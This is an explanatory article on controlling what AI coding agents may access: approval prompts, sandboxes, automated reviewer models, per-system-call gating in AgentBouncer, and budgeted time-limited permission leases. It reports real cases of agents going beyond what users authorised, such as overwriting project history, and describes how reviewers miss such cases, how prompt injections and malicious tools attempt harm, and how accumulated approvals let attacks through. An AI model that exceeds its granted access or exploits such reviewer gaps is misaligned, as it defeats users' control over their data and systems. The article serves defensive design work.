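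Yan can't explain why this group approved more. Not every approval was a mistake. All 31 participants in this group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would be glad of it. However, participants also approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages. In this scripted day, choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and no necessary ones.

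After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action was statistically significant. The choices were also broad, so some people may have picked "ask" because "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride they wanted. With more specific rules, fewer people might have picked "ask".

A user can apply this to the sales agent by refusing some access outright. The agent has no reason to read login keys or another client's folder, so a `deny` rule works better than a prompt. Prompts suit decisions the user can't make in advance, such as how to handle a new currency.

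### Sandboxes that make prompts rarer

If people read the first few prompts more carefully than the fiftieth, a harness should ask less often. A sandbox helps because commands inside it can run without a prompt. In *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025), Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It didn't detail how it measured this, and the result would differ for people whose work needs more access.

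Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone.

### Automated reviewers

A second model can answer the remaining requests for more access. In Codex, the setting `approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"` sends them to a separate agent, which judges how risky the action is and whether the user has authorised it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that only the reviewer changes, and the main agent keeps the same sandbox and limits. If the reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

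In OpenAI's example, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so the user would have been interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

Claude Code's auto mode works similarly, but the reviewer also checks shell commands, web requests and other actions that don't need to leave a sandbox. File reads and edits inside the project skip this check. For everything else, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read. The agent therefore can't use explanations to justify its request, and instructions planted in a file don't reach the reviewer directly.

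The review starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, and a slower check then looks again at whatever the first one flagged. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to the user. Auto mode ignores rules that allow any Python command, because those would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

In Anthropic's March tests, this process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

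In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. Auto mode compares very well with tired people clicking through prompts, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step back for someone who checks every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

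Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts by an outside company succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence for the reviewer, because the models resisted nearly all of the attempts without it, with only 0.09% succeeding on average.

A reviewer that looks for harm can approve a lot of access that the task doesn't need, as auto mode did in Sharma and colleagues' tests.

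Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an automated reviewer can make mistakes or be misled, so it doesn't guarantee security. But it can work inside a fixed outer limit that no approval can widen. The user has to set up that limit, because Codex's reviewer can approve running a command outside the sandbox. If the whole agent runs in a container that holds only `~/sales` and a new output folder, a bad approval can't expose the user's login keys.

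### A decision on each file access

Both reviewers judge a command before it runs, so they may not see what the program does once it starts. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) moves the decision to the program's system calls, so a model can decide on the exact file that `summary.py` tries to open, whatever the command looked like.

When a program tries to open a file, start another program or contact a host, the kernel holds the request until AgentBouncer allows or refuses it. AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision from the same run, then checks a fixed list of 60 harmless kinds of access, such as reading system libraries. If neither covers the request, a model judges whether it is safe and whether the task needs it. The model refuses unsafe requests, and it requires higher confidence that a request is safe when the task's need for it is less clear.

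Whether AgentBouncer should grant a request can depend on the task. It should let an agent add a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs when a terminal opens, if the user asked for a change to terminal settings, but refuse the same edit if the user asked only for a correction to a README file.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 attacks with real programming tasks and delivered each in four ways, including prompt injections and malicious tools. In one case, a tool described as a code checker also tried to delete a system file. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion but let the tool finish its check, and the agent completed the task.

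| | No protection | Fixed list only | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, of 340 | 99.4% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Tasks solved without an attack | 71.5% | 8.2% | 72.9% |

A typical task involved about 28,000 requests, but the model had to decide only 7.8 of them. The system added $0.0036 and 47 seconds per task, roughly doubling the time.

Joos and Pradel take the 8.2% as evidence that fixed permissions can't suit open-ended tasks. But the comparison is unfair to ordinary sandboxes, because the fixed list they tested didn't let the agent write in the project at all. Codex's default sandbox allows this, as any sensible one would. The result shows that a badly chosen set of fixed permissions ruins the work. A fairer test would compare AgentBouncer with a sandbox made for programming.

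Most of the 36 attacks that got through were single steps whose harm wasn't obvious, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Two succeeded because of access accumulated from earlier approvals. To save time, the model can extend an approval to a whole folder. In one run, it approved reading a harmless file about the processor and extended that approval to all of `/sys`, where Linux keeps information about the system. A malicious tool later read a different setting there without another check. AgentBouncer discards its decisions after each run, so a mistake like this doesn't affect the next task.

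Users can add their own refusals to the fixed list, and these override the list's permissions. For the sales report, a rule against reading `~/.ssh` would block access to the keys without relying on the model's judgment.

### Leasing access at a price

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" least privilege, in which an agent leases extra access for a limited time and each minute uses up part of a budget. The agent also has a small baseline of access that doesn't draw on the budget. Its owner limits what it can lease, and a separate ceiling forbids dangerous combinations of access regardless of how much budget is left. When a lease ends or the budget runs out, the agent loses the extra access whether or not it cooperates.

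The price per minute is

price = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w measures how powerful one leased permission is, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing. Each h is a penalty added for repeated requests in a short time, and s is the multiplier for getting close to a forbidden combination.

In their example, an agent has to repair a public software project. It has already read public bug reports, which are untrusted input under Meta's Rule of Two, so s is 1.5.

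1. The agent leases read access to the code for six minutes to find the fault. The price is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute, or 9 units in all.
2. It then adds write access. Writing to a public project is a way to communicate externally, so s rises to 3. The second request also brings a surcharge of about 1.22. Both permissions together cost 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute.
3. After six more minutes, which cost about 84 units, the agent has fixed the fault and returns both permissions.

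The total is 93 units. Leasing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units, at 12 units a minute. Most of the reduction comes from returning access early, since holding both permissions for only the 12 minutes the agent needed would have used 144.

The prices therefore give the agent a reason to return access it no longer needs. A program can make this calculation for every file, which a person could hardly do.

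The design is also meant to reduce the number of questions the owner has to answer. In a simulated attack, a planted instruction makes an agent request one private project after another. After eight, the agent doesn't have enough of its access budget left for the ninth, and the system combines that request and the next 21 into a single question. An owner who sees a request for 22 private projects while the agent is summarizing bug reports has a good chance of noticing the problem. By then the agent has had access to eight other private projects, and the ceiling stops it from publishing their contents.

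Permanent access would change more slowly. The system would propose adding a permission to the baseline if an agent keeps leasing it, and removing one that goes unused. The owner would decide in both cases. Parkinson and colleagues warn that even here, additions that seem reasonable one at a time can add up to too much access.

Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers as illustrations. The idea is still untested, so nobody knows whether a model would respond to the prices or how often a budget would run out during honest work. A price per minute also does little against a fast leak, because a program can send a stolen key in less than a second. Where misuse can't be undone, they recommend either forbidding access or requiring approval for each use.
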